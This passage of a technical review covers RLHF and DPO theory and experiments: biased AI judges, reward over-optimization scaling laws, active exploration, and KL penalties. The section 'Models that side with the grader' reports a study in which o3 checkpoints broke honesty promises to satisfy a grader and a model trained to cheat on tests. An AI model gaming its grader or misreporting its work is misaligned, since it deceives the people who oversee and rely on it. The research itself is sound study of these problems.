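A judge that ranks responses perfectly can still make the policy worse. If it always picks the response with the higher reward, its labels contain no information about the size of the reward gap, and DPO can keep reducing its loss by making the implicit gaps larger. In the three-response example, the policy then moves towards always giving the third response, which at beta = 0.5 is worse than not training. The pairs in *RLHF Workflow* are labelled this way, with the top-scoring response always winning. Finite training and limits on the reward range keep the gaps finite, but the result is not necessarily the Gibbs policy of the proxy's reward.

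### Agreement with people can fall during training

Developers often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of responses. The judge with the length bonus of 0.8 ranks responses 2 and 3 in the wrong order and the other two pairs correctly. It picks the response that most people prefer in 81% of pairs of different responses from the untrained model, but in only 32% of such pairs from the policy trained on the judge's labels at beta = 0.5.

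The judge is the same after training, but training has removed most of the bad responses it could recognize, and most of the remaining comparisons are between a good response and one it overrates. Agreement on the starting model's responses is therefore a poor predictor of the loss after training, unless the trained policy stays close to the starting model. Position bias, which affected the AI judges in Xu and colleagues' study of cyclic preferences, is less dangerous in this respect than length bias. Developers can average over both orders to correct for position, but length is a property of the response, so the policy can learn to exploit it.

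### Measurements of over-optimization

In the table for the biased judge, the average reward from people rises as beta falls to 0.5 and then drops, while the judge's reward keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of people, which labelled the data for smaller proxy models. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward follows

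d (a - b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its dataset. The formula reaches its peak at d = exp(a/b - 1) and returns to zero at a distance e times as large. If the gold reward peaks at a divergence of 10, for example, the formula predicts that the whole gain has disappeared by about 74.

The experiments also tested the KL penalty as a safeguard. At a given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty reached a higher proxy reward, but its gold reward was not measurably better. The penalty can still stop a policy from moving too far.

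DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. After M comparisons, a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most

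s times the square root of 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}.

The logarithm comes from taking the best of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a fraction p of these, about 2pM, suit a given prompt. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s is typically about s√(2 log n) above the mean. Once the KL divergence K exceeds log(2pM), moving further from the starting model cannot increase the maximum gain. If p stays fixed, doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit on K by only log 2, or about 0.7.

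Tests of the law used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If log M is the limiting factor, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the gain by only about 22%.

This progress is much slower than the bandit theorems guarantee because the assumptions differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that a label on one response gives no information about responses outside the data, whereas the bandit theorems assume a known reward class in which labels generalize. The logarithmic law still fitted their experiments well, even though they used ordinary neural reward models, which do generalize.

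Retraining the proxy reward model on new labels can reduce its error. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses from the latest policy. In each round, they fitted a new, much smaller reward model to the labels and ran PPO against it. Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round, and fitting the reward model to all the accumulated data worked far better than the alternatives. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Restarting from the original model was more reliable than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

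### Models that side with the grader

A policy can also learn about the labeller itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards when users or developers want something else. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took checkpoints from an o3 training run that included no safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

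Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. At a late checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents lowered the early-checkpoint rate well below its original level, so they may also have made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

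The same trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over harmless style choices such as the type of quotation marks. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more on average, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed little over training. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

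The o3 run points to a limit of the bandit model, although that run trained capabilities and is not an example of preference-based RLHF. The bandit model describes a policy only by its responses to prompts from a fixed distribution. If the grader rewards what users want on all those prompts, a model that pursues what users want and one that pursues the grader's reward can give the same responses and so be the same policy in this framework. They may behave differently on new prompts, but J does not measure that difference.

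### Reward models that suggest, people who label

In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) use reward models only to help choose which policy writes the responses. People still label every comparison. A biased reward model can therefore waste labels, but the labels still record human preferences and the learning goal stays the same.

The method relies on a property of the KL penalty. Let R be the reward range, and measure coverage by the average of pi_opt/pi over the optimal policy's responses. For any policy pi that the method considers,

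coverage <= 1 + kappa (J(pi_opt) - J(pi))/beta,

where kappa is about e^(2R/beta). A policy with a high value therefore also covers the optimal policy well, so the learner can choose data-collecting policies by their value alone.

Their algorithm, TPO, starts with W reward models of unknown quality. It spends a small share of its rounds on an ordinary online method such as XPO. In the remaining rounds, it chooses among the reward models' Gibbs policies and a policy fitted offline to all the human labels so far. It estimates the values of the Gibbs policies optimistically, so that each is tested adequately, and the value of the fitted policy pessimistically. In every round, people compare a response from the chosen policy with one from the reference policy.

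Let g be the shortfall of the best of the W policies. For up to about W^2/g^2 rounds, regret after T rounds is at most of order W times the square root of T, ignoring factors that depend on the reward range. With four reward models (W = 4) and g = 0.1, this phase lasts about 1,600 rounds. After enough further rounds, the bound is of order the square root of T and does not depend on W or the complexity of the policy class.

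The coverage bound can take a very long time to fall. At beta = 0.1 and R = 1, kappa is about 490 million, so the bound reaches 2 only when the shortfall is about 2 x 10^-10. The guarantee for the early phase is more useful, because a good reward model can save labels from the start.

For experiments, Huang and colleagues replaced the value estimates with win rates against the current policy. They trained T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, to summarize news articles, with a larger reward model in place of the human labeller. To suggest responses, they used four imperfect sources, including a word-overlap score and two larger T5 models. After three rounds, the method beat iterative DPO in 54.0% of comparisons and roughly equalled a version that always used the best source (50.6%). By then it had switched back to its own policy, because the sources no longer won often enough against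 it.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Simply adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels removes little of the judge's bias. If 10% of the labels in the three-response example come from people and the rest from the judge with the 0.8 length bonus, the fitted reward keeps about 90% of the bias. At beta = 0.5, the loss falls by about a fifth, from 0.153 to 0.123.

The learner may need fewer human labels if it uses them only to correct the judge. It can model the reward as the judge's reward r_p plus an unknown correction, and fit the correction to human comparisons. The 2024 theorem by Zhao and colleagues then applies with the class of possible corrections in place of the full reward class. If the correction class is small, both batches of human labels can be small too.

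Suppose the developer knows that the judge's only fault is a fixed bonus for the long response. With about 430 human comparisons between the second and third responses, the developer can estimate the bonus to within about 0.1, and the expected loss drops to about 0.002. The saving in labels depends on knowing what kind of error to look for. If the judge could be wrong about anything, the class of corrections is as large as the original reward class, and using the judge saves no labels in the worst case.

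Pessimism addresses error from limited data rather than bias in the judge. Xiong and colleagues prove that a learner with a fixed dataset can subtract an uncertainty term from its objective and, with high probability, do no worse than the reference policy, however poor the coverage. In earlier experiments with neural networks, penalizing disagreement among several reward models reduced over-optimization. But reward models fitted to the same judge's labels share its bias, so their scores may agree and still be wrong. In the three-response example, if a judge overrated the first response by 1.3, the Gibbs policy for the judge's rewards at beta = 0.1 would have a regularized value of -0.04 under human preferences, below the reference policy's 0.350.

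*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tries to get more from each expert judgement by collecting written feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5 is trained to write plans for alignment research experiments and also grades them, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert. Scoring every training response with the expert would be impractical, so the grader receives the expert's comments on a limited number of plans. The evaluation measures how much of the benefit of full expert scoring the method recovers and how many expert samples it needs. Because the expert is also an AI model, this measures how well the grader learns to imitate that model, and any difference between the expert and human researchers remains.

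## 2024 to 2026: Experiments on active exploration

Researchers have tested exploration on language models by changing three things: whether comparisons are fresh or logged, which prompts and pairs of responses go to the labeller, and which responses the model samples. Many papers change more than one of these and report only the combined gain. When the three are separated, the evidence is strongest for using fresh data, while experiments on choosing which pairs to label have produced sharply conflicting results.

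### Fresh comparisons against logged ones

Training on fresh comparisons usually works better than training on logged ones, including in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues and of Lanchantin and colleagues. The exceptions involved poor labellers, such as an AI judge no larger than the model it judged. Tang and colleagues (2024) also found a clear advantage for online methods in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, according to *Efficient Exploration at Scale*.

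*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, reports a larger experiment. The researchers started from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and maths. They simulated the labellers with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model scored both responses to a prompt, and the winner was sampled using the Bradley-Terry probability. The researchers also used the reward model to compute win rates against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

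The offline learner trained only on labelled responses from the starting model. The online learner updated its reward model and its policy after every 64 labels. A third version, information-directed exploration, also chose which pairs to label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that the offline learner reached with 200,000.

This tenfold saving combines the effects of fresh data, choosing which pairs to label, and extra computation. The comparison holds only the number of labels equal. For every 64 labels, the online versions trained the policy on 512 ordered pairs of responses and the offline version on 128. The researchers tuned all the versions, including the offline baseline, by trial and error. Online training was unstable, and its win rate eventually collapsed until they added a small positive constant to every training signal.

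The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels. The projection assumes that the win rate after n labels follows

1 - 0.5 (n/a)^(-b),

with a and b fitted separately to each method. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exploring learner's b has to be about 2.2 times the offline learner's. The offline curve also has to keep its shape from 200,000 labels to a billion, which nobody has tested.

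### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had studied pair selection in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They trained only a reward model and left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged. For each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses and the learner selected two for labelling. A separate reward model, based on Gemini Pro, supplied the labels. In testing, the trained reward model selected the response it scored highest out of 100 for each of 2,048 new prompts.

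They compared four ways of picking the pair:

- Passive sampling takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high estimated reward.
- Infomax takes the pair on which an ensemble of ten reward models disagrees most about the win probability.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a reward model from the ensemble at random and takes its favourite response, then repeats this until it has two different responses.

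Averaged over five seeds, double Thompson sampling performed best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept gathering information about responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

The passive baseline was weak because the language model never improved, so neither did its response pairs. Boltzmann exploration is a fairer baseline because it picks better responses as the reward model learns, but double Thompson sampling beat it too. On one prompt, the labeller preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, Boltzmann exploration still favoured the less preferred one, while double Thompson sampling had made the same mistake but corrected it. A greedy learner without an exploration bonus can get stuck in the same way.

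The 2026 experiment used the infomax rule again, with an ensemble of 100 small networks that added less than 5% to the reward model's parameter count. The policy generated 16 responses per prompt, and the learner labelled the pair on which the ensemble disagreed most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, the rule selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral" rather than two responses that both meant positive. Infomax may have worked better this time because the policy was also learning, so fewer of its responses were obviously poor.

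The right baseline for information-directed exploration is the ordinary online learner, which chose two of the 16 responses at random for labelling. Information-directed exploration did better, but the paper plots the two curves without giving the size of the gap or the number of training runs behind them.

### Small budgets and human labels

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used a rule that takes less compute because it needs no ensemble. They sampled two responses to each of several thousand prompts and labelled the 128 pairs with the largest gaps in DPO's implicit reward. If the implicit reward ranks such a pair wrongly, the label produces a large update. A second version first narrowed the prompts to those where the model's responses were least predictable, as measured by entropy.

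The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, trained to continue film reviews positively (the IMDB task), and a Pythia model with 805 million, trained to summarize Reddit posts (TL;DR). GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. Training restarted from the original model after each batch of labels. The table shows win rates averaged over nine seeds, against the starting model on IMDB and against human-written summaries on TL;DR.

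| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Largest reward gap | Largest gap, high-entropy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| IMDB | 256 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | 512 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| IMDB | 768 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| TL;DR | 128 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| TL;DR | 256 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TL;DR | 384 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| TL;DR | 512 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

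The standard errors are at most 0.012, so the largest gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The rule makes no clear difference in the first batch because every implicit reward is zero before training, so the rule has nothing to rank. On IMDB, the version with both steps did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, also let the learner choose prompts. Their bandit algorithm picks the prompt for which the value of the best response is most uncertain, then compares a random response to the one with the highest plausible value. The guarantee covers the worst prompt, whereas J averages over prompts. Comparing a real answer to a random string of tokens is useless, so the language-model version doesn't use this scheme. It instead estimates the uncertainty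 of a DPO-trained model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

One set of experiments used GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including HH-RLHF and new collections of haikus and quiz questions. With a limited number of human preferences, the reported gains relative to the baselines can exceed 13%.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used human labels throughout. The learner chose from a pool of response pairs that people had already compared, and received each label only after choosing the pair. Gleave and Irving had earlier selected pairs by uncertainty and found no benefit over random choice. Melo and colleagues attribute this to poor uncertainty estimates and to redundancy, since a learner that selects pairs in batches can pick many that teach it the same thing.

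Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. It represents prompts by a frozen language model's internal features and estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks. To learn the preference model, it needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries. These reductions, by factors of about 1.5 and 3, are smaller than the tenfold reduction with simulated labels. They also apply only to predicting preferences, because Melo and colleagues did not train a policy on the resulting model.

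### Random selection in online DPO

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a selection rule much like that of Muldrew and colleagues and found little or no benefit. The rule, which they call APL, also keeps high-entropy prompts and then picks the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. The baseline picks random pairs of fresh responses from the same model, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection.

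The experiments trained Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback. Each run had 625 steps of 64 pairs and used each label four times, which implies about 10,000 labels per run. Each setting had three seeds. The labels came from three reward models and the GPT-5 family, and the judge that supplied the labels also computed the win rate against the starting model.

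| Judge | Settings | APL ahead | Random ahead | Average difference, APL minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 3 | 3 | 0 | +7.5 points |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 2 | 7 | -4.5 points |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 5 | 4 | +0.5 points |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | 6 | -7.6 points |

APL did worse than random selection in every setting with a GPT-5 judge. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where the model trained with random selection won 85.1% of comparisons with the starting model and the one trained with APL won 66.4%. APL's lead under Beaver came almost entirely from Gemma-2B, whose win rate varied by about 20 percentage points between seeds with either method.

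A model could also reach a high win rate while its responses degenerated. In a run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With Beaver as the judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while APL left it unchanged. The figures for random selection are consistent with a drop of nearly 30 points in just one of the three runs.

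They suggest that APL may protect fragile models from such collapses. Their UltraFeedback results do not support this, since with each method, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in three of the nine settings.

Oh and colleagues explain the lack of benefit in two ways. A model that generates its own candidates already produces relevant and varied pairs, so even randomly chosen pairs are informative for training. Modern base models also already contain most of the necessary knowledge, so preference training mainly adjusts their style. APL took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra time might be justified if it saved expensive human labels, but APL did not save any here.

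They also note that the study is limited to one selection method, two preference datasets and models of at most 7 billion parameters. They leave open whether the result holds for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

### Near-ties, wide uncertainty and large gaps

APL labels the pairs on which the model is most confident, while ensemble methods select uncertain pairs. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for labelling near-ties, because a learner should stop requesting labels for a pair once it has determined which response is better.

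Suppose the estimated reward gap is 1.5, give or take 1, for one pair and 0.1, give or take 0.3, for another. A rule that selects the pair with the widest uncertainty would label the first. Zhao and Jun would label the second, because it is the only pair whose winner is in doubt. Their design allocates labels to minimize the largest ratio of a pair's uncertainty to the size of its true reward gap. The true gaps are unknown, so an adaptive algorithm approximates this design. They prove that, when reward gaps are bounded, the number of labels is close to the minimum for a given problem, up to a constant that depends on the bound. They also report that their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets and synthetic data.

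They aim to rank every pair correctly, which differs from maximizing J. In the example, suppose the reference policy gives both responses equally often, beta = 0.5, and each pair's true gap is at the low end of its range. The error on the first pair lowers the regularized value by 0.085, even though the learner ranks the responses correctly. The error on the second pair reverses the ranking but lowers the value by only 0.022. Labelling near-ties therefore suits a reward model that must predict individual preferences, but it can waste labels when the goal is a good KL-regularized policy.

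### Changing what the model samples

Selection can only choose among responses the model writes. XPO, VPO and SELM instead add a term to the DPO loss that pushes the policy towards new responses. Xie and colleagues tested XPO over three rounds with the starting model and prompts from *RLHF Workflow*. A preference model labelled one pair per prompt, about 60,000 pairs in all. The baseline, iterative DPO, was the same procedure without the extra term.

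| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Llama-3-8B | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, third round | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Final model from *RLHF Workflow* | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO's gains over iterative DPO on the two chat benchmarks are 2.0 and 2.3 points. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different seeds, so these gains could be due to chance. XPO was also slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first round. In later tests, Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between XPO and iterative DPO.

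The final model from *RLHF Workflow* learned from the best and worst of several responses to each prompt, using four times as many samples as XPO. It scored higher than XPO on two of the three benchmarks, so sampling more responses and labelling the best and worst is a serious alternative to adding an exploration term.

According to Xie and colleagues, exploration also helped in the VPO and SELM experiments, although the reference policy was not fixed in the SELM runs.

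Ye and Ng (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models*, changed the sampling procedure. Their method, PRS, generates half of its samples as first attempts, picks the one with the highest reward, and generates the other half as revisions of it. They trained Llama-2-13B to imitate the best response to each prompt, as scored by UltraRM-13B. Training ran for three rounds of 10,000 prompts, with 16 samples per prompt.

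PRS won 86.9% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on the original AlpacaEval, while ordinary sampling won 80.4%. But PRS also added a sentence to each prompt asking for detailed, in-depth answers. Ordinary sampling with the same sentence won 85.1%, so the sentence accounts for about 70% of the gain. Ye and Ng acknowledge that detailed answers tend to score higher on this benchmark and that UltraRM gives them higher scores.

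Two other tests avoid this problem. The first used neither the added sentence nor training, and PRS beat ordinary best-of-n sampling by 2.2 to 4.1 points on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 across three models and two sample sizes. The second gave both methods the same keywords for summarizing news and scored each summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. Over five runs, PRS averaged 29.0 and ordinary sampling 28.4, a small but statistically significant difference. Revising good responses therefore seems to help, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

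### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from weak baselines. Google DeepMind measured its tenfold savings against a language model that never learned in the 2024 work, and against an offline learner in the 2026 work. Muldrew and colleagues and Oh and colleagues used stronger baselines that sampled fresh responses from the latest policy, and the benefit over these ranged from a few points to negative. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* puts the savings in earlier work at two to five times.

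Oh and colleagues argue that ordinary sampling may already supply enough exploration. The theory of greedy sampling supports this when the starting model gives good responses fairly often. But choosing pairs can still help even with a strong model and fresh samples. The 2026 Google DeepMind experiment found a benefit from it while sampling fresh responses from a larger model than any Oh and colleagues used.

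The selection rule is a more likely cause. A large gap in implicit reward shows that the model is confident, and if the gap is real, the model can already predict the label and has little to learn from it. The rule works when the model is often confidently wrong, and Muldrew and colleagues found many such pairs in their small models. An ensemble can distinguish large gaps that the data support from those that are still uncertain. Oh and colleagues also chose pairs without a separate reward model, and the Google DeepMind team found that online training without one was not competitive.

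The largest-gap rule's advantage on IMDB shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 at 768. On TL;DR, it grew from 1 point at 256 labels to 4 at 512, so label budgets alone do not explain the pattern.

Simulated labellers could favour ensemble methods, because a simulator that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly satisfies the learner's assumptions. Human labellers agree with each other only about 60% to 75% of the time, according to Melo and colleagues. But Oh and colleagues also used automated judges, so simulation alone cannot explain their negative result.

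Biased judges make all these results harder to interpret, especially when the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the final model. Length bias can inflate the gains from methods that produce longer answers, as in the PRS experiment. A judge can also reward a model for not answering, as happened with the Gemma-2B model. XPO's main benchmarks used different judges from the one that labelled its training data, but its gains were within the variation between seeds.

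One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Starting from the same model, it would compare random pairs, largest-gap pairs and pairs chosen by an ensemble, all drawn from the same fresh responses and given equal training computation. An offline version would measure the value of fresh data, and versions with XPO's extra term or PRS would measure the value of changing the samples. Researchers would repeat the comparison with label totals from about 500 to 100,000, using human labels for at least the smaller totals. People who had not supplied training labels would judge the final models, with answer length controlled.

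The prompts should also vary in how often the starting model answers them well. If ordinary sampling already explores enough, choosing pairs should help only on prompts where the model rarely answers well. If the selection rule is the problem, the ensemble should beat random selection even on prompts where the largest-gap rule does not.

Such an experiment needs more seeds than most of these studies used. If the win rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, detecting a 4-point gain with 80% probability takes about four runs per method, and detecting a 2-point gain like XPO's takes about 16.

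## Which assumptions language-model training meets in 2026

The bandit theorems apply to a training run only to the extent that the run resembles the bandit model. Some of their assumptions only shorten the proofs, but others are necessary for the conclusions.

| Assumption | Current training | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards a fixed starting model | Many runs drop the penalty or move the reference | Fast rates give way to square-root rates |
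| Reverse KL | Some implementations follow the gradient of forward KL | The 1/epsilon rate can survive, but the limit on coverage does not |
| True reward in the learner's class | Nobody can verify this for a neural network | A loss in every round that more data cannot remove |
| Labels from one stable preference | Labels combine the judgements of many people | The learner fits a blend, often on the wrong scale |
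| Prompts drawn independently from one distribution | Developers filter and sort prompts | The guarantee covers only the training prompts |
| A response as a single action | True of one-shot answers, but not of agents | Larger bounds, and no simple Gibbs formula |

### Runs with and without a KL penalty

Many developers of open models now train without a KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this common practice and reports that it caused neither over-optimization nor instability. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that large open reinforcement learning systems have converged on omitting it, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) lists no KL term in any of its five runs. These runs rely largely on checkable tasks, where errors in a learned reward are less dangerous. But *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also omit the penalty in their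 RLHF stages, where a reward model scores the responses.

Other runs keep a weak penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trains one model with a coefficient of 0.001 and replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for maths. The research runs in *GrowMTP* (2026) are closer to the theory, with a coefficient of 0.01 and the initial checkpoint as the reference throughout.

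A model trained without the penalty can still stay close to its starting point, because training also stops after a limited number of small updates. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) tested this on helpfulness prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Without a reference, GRPO's KL divergence from the starting model rose from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations, while PPO's levelled off at around 0.43. The paper interprets the steady rise as over-optimization, but the divergence also rises when a policy is really improving.

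A KL term can also limit the size of each update without tying the model to its starting point, if it measures distance from the policy that just generated the responses. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without such a term when the reward came only at the end of a task.

Some pipelines now end with a stage that has no reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains specialist models with GRPO but replaces its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which a student learns to imitate teachers on responses that the student generates. By the shortfall identity, minimizing the reverse KL divergence to a teacher is the same as maximizing J for the teacher's implicit reward. The bounds on preference labels don't apply to this stage because it collects no such labels.

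### Coefficients on the theory's scale

Published coefficients are not directly comparable with beta in the theorems, most of which assume rewards between 0 and 1. If a reward model's scores span a range of R, dividing the whole objective by R gives an equivalent problem with

beta = coefficient / R.

A coefficient of 0.1 with scores that span 10 points therefore corresponds to beta = 0.01 once the scores are rescaled to a unit range. The labels remain just as lopsided after this conversion because, under Bradley-Terry, they still depend on the original reward gaps, so the factors exponential in R remain.

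GRPO's KL coefficient needs another correction because standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation s within each group of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss, whereas PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward. GRPO's division therefore changes the reward but not the penalty, so the equivalent beta is the coefficient times s. If a model solves a problem half the time, s is 0.5 and the coefficient of 0.01 in *GrowMTP* becomes 0.005. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, s is about 0.1 and beta is about 0.001. The penalty is weakest relative to the reward on problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group's average without dividing by s, so its coefficients don't need this correction.

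The table shows what these values imply. The third column uses the earlier estimate for BT-UCB with 100 linear features.

| beta | Accuracy below which the penalty saves comparisons | Comparisons before the logarithmic bound is smaller | Greedy-sampling factor e^(1/beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 million | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 million | 3 x 10^43 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 billion | 10^434 |

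In its run with a KL coefficient of 0.001, *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 512 responses per step, so 10 billion samples would take about 20 million steps. Over a realistic training length, a penalty this weak gives the same rates as no penalty. Regret grows like the square root of T, and learning requires about 1/epsilon^2 comparisons. Only bounds that do not contain beta remain useful, such as Xiong and colleagues' 2023 guarantee and BT-UCB's square-root bound.

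### A reference that moves

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, argues for keeping the penalty but moving the reference. The researchers found that the penalty helped keep responses varied and training stable but could eventually dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so they periodically reset the reference to a recent policy. They suggest that the argument for dropping the penalty often applies to base models without supervised fine-tuning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* is a counterexample, because it omits the penalty for a model that has already had such fine-tuning.

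Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resets. If every stage reaches its Gibbs policy exactly, the average reward after t stages falls short of the highest possible reward by at most

(beta/t) log C,

where C is the starting model's response coverage, the average number of samples needed to get an optimal response. With a fixed reference, beta would have to be about as small as the target accuracy.

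The theorem also allows each stage to be solved approximately. With beta = 1 and C = 100, training needs at most 53 stages to come within 0.1 of the highest reward. On at least 78% of prompts, every policy during training gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model does. But each stage must end within a KL divergence of about 10^-8 of its target, which is far closer than developers can verify for a language model.

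Resets make optimization easier but do not reduce the number of labels needed. Because they weaken the effective penalty, an error in a fixed reward estimate does as much harm after 53 exact stages at beta = 1 as after a single stage at beta = 1/53, or about 0.019. If the estimate changes between stages, the stages produce the Gibbs policy for the average estimate at that weaker penalty.

### Forward KL in place of reverse KL

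Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. A developer can end up with forward KL by accident. A common estimator of the penalty is

u - log u - 1, with u = pi_ref(token) / pi(token).

The average of this estimate over tokens sampled from the current policy equals the reverse KL divergence. But if training differentiates the estimate without accounting for how the update changes which tokens the policy samples, the average gradient is that of forward KL. This gradient is very large for tokens that are common under the reference policy and rare under the current one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such gradients. It multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it, which makes the average gradient that of reverse KL.

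In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues showed that the optimal policy under forward KL is

pi(a) = beta pi_ref(a) / (lambda - r(a)),

where lambda is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example at beta = 0.1, this gives 0.049, 0.057 and 0.894, while the reverse KL optimum gives the worst response only about once in 10,000 samples. Forward KL preserves common responses even when they are bad.

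Forward KL also permits huge increases in the probability of rare responses. In the earlier example of a single good response with reference probability e^-30, a learner that misses it at beta = 0.1 loses almost nothing under reverse KL. Under forward KL, the optimum gives that response 90% of the time, and a learner that misses it loses 0.67. The guarantee for greedy sampling relies on the exp(1/beta) limit on coverage, which therefore does not hold under forward KL.

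The 1/epsilon rate still holds under forward KL, but the bound of Zhao and colleagues depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy. A weak penalty again gives the 1/epsilon^2 rate. Their results cover fixed datasets with numerical ratings, and the 1/epsilon rate remains unproved for online learning from comparisons.

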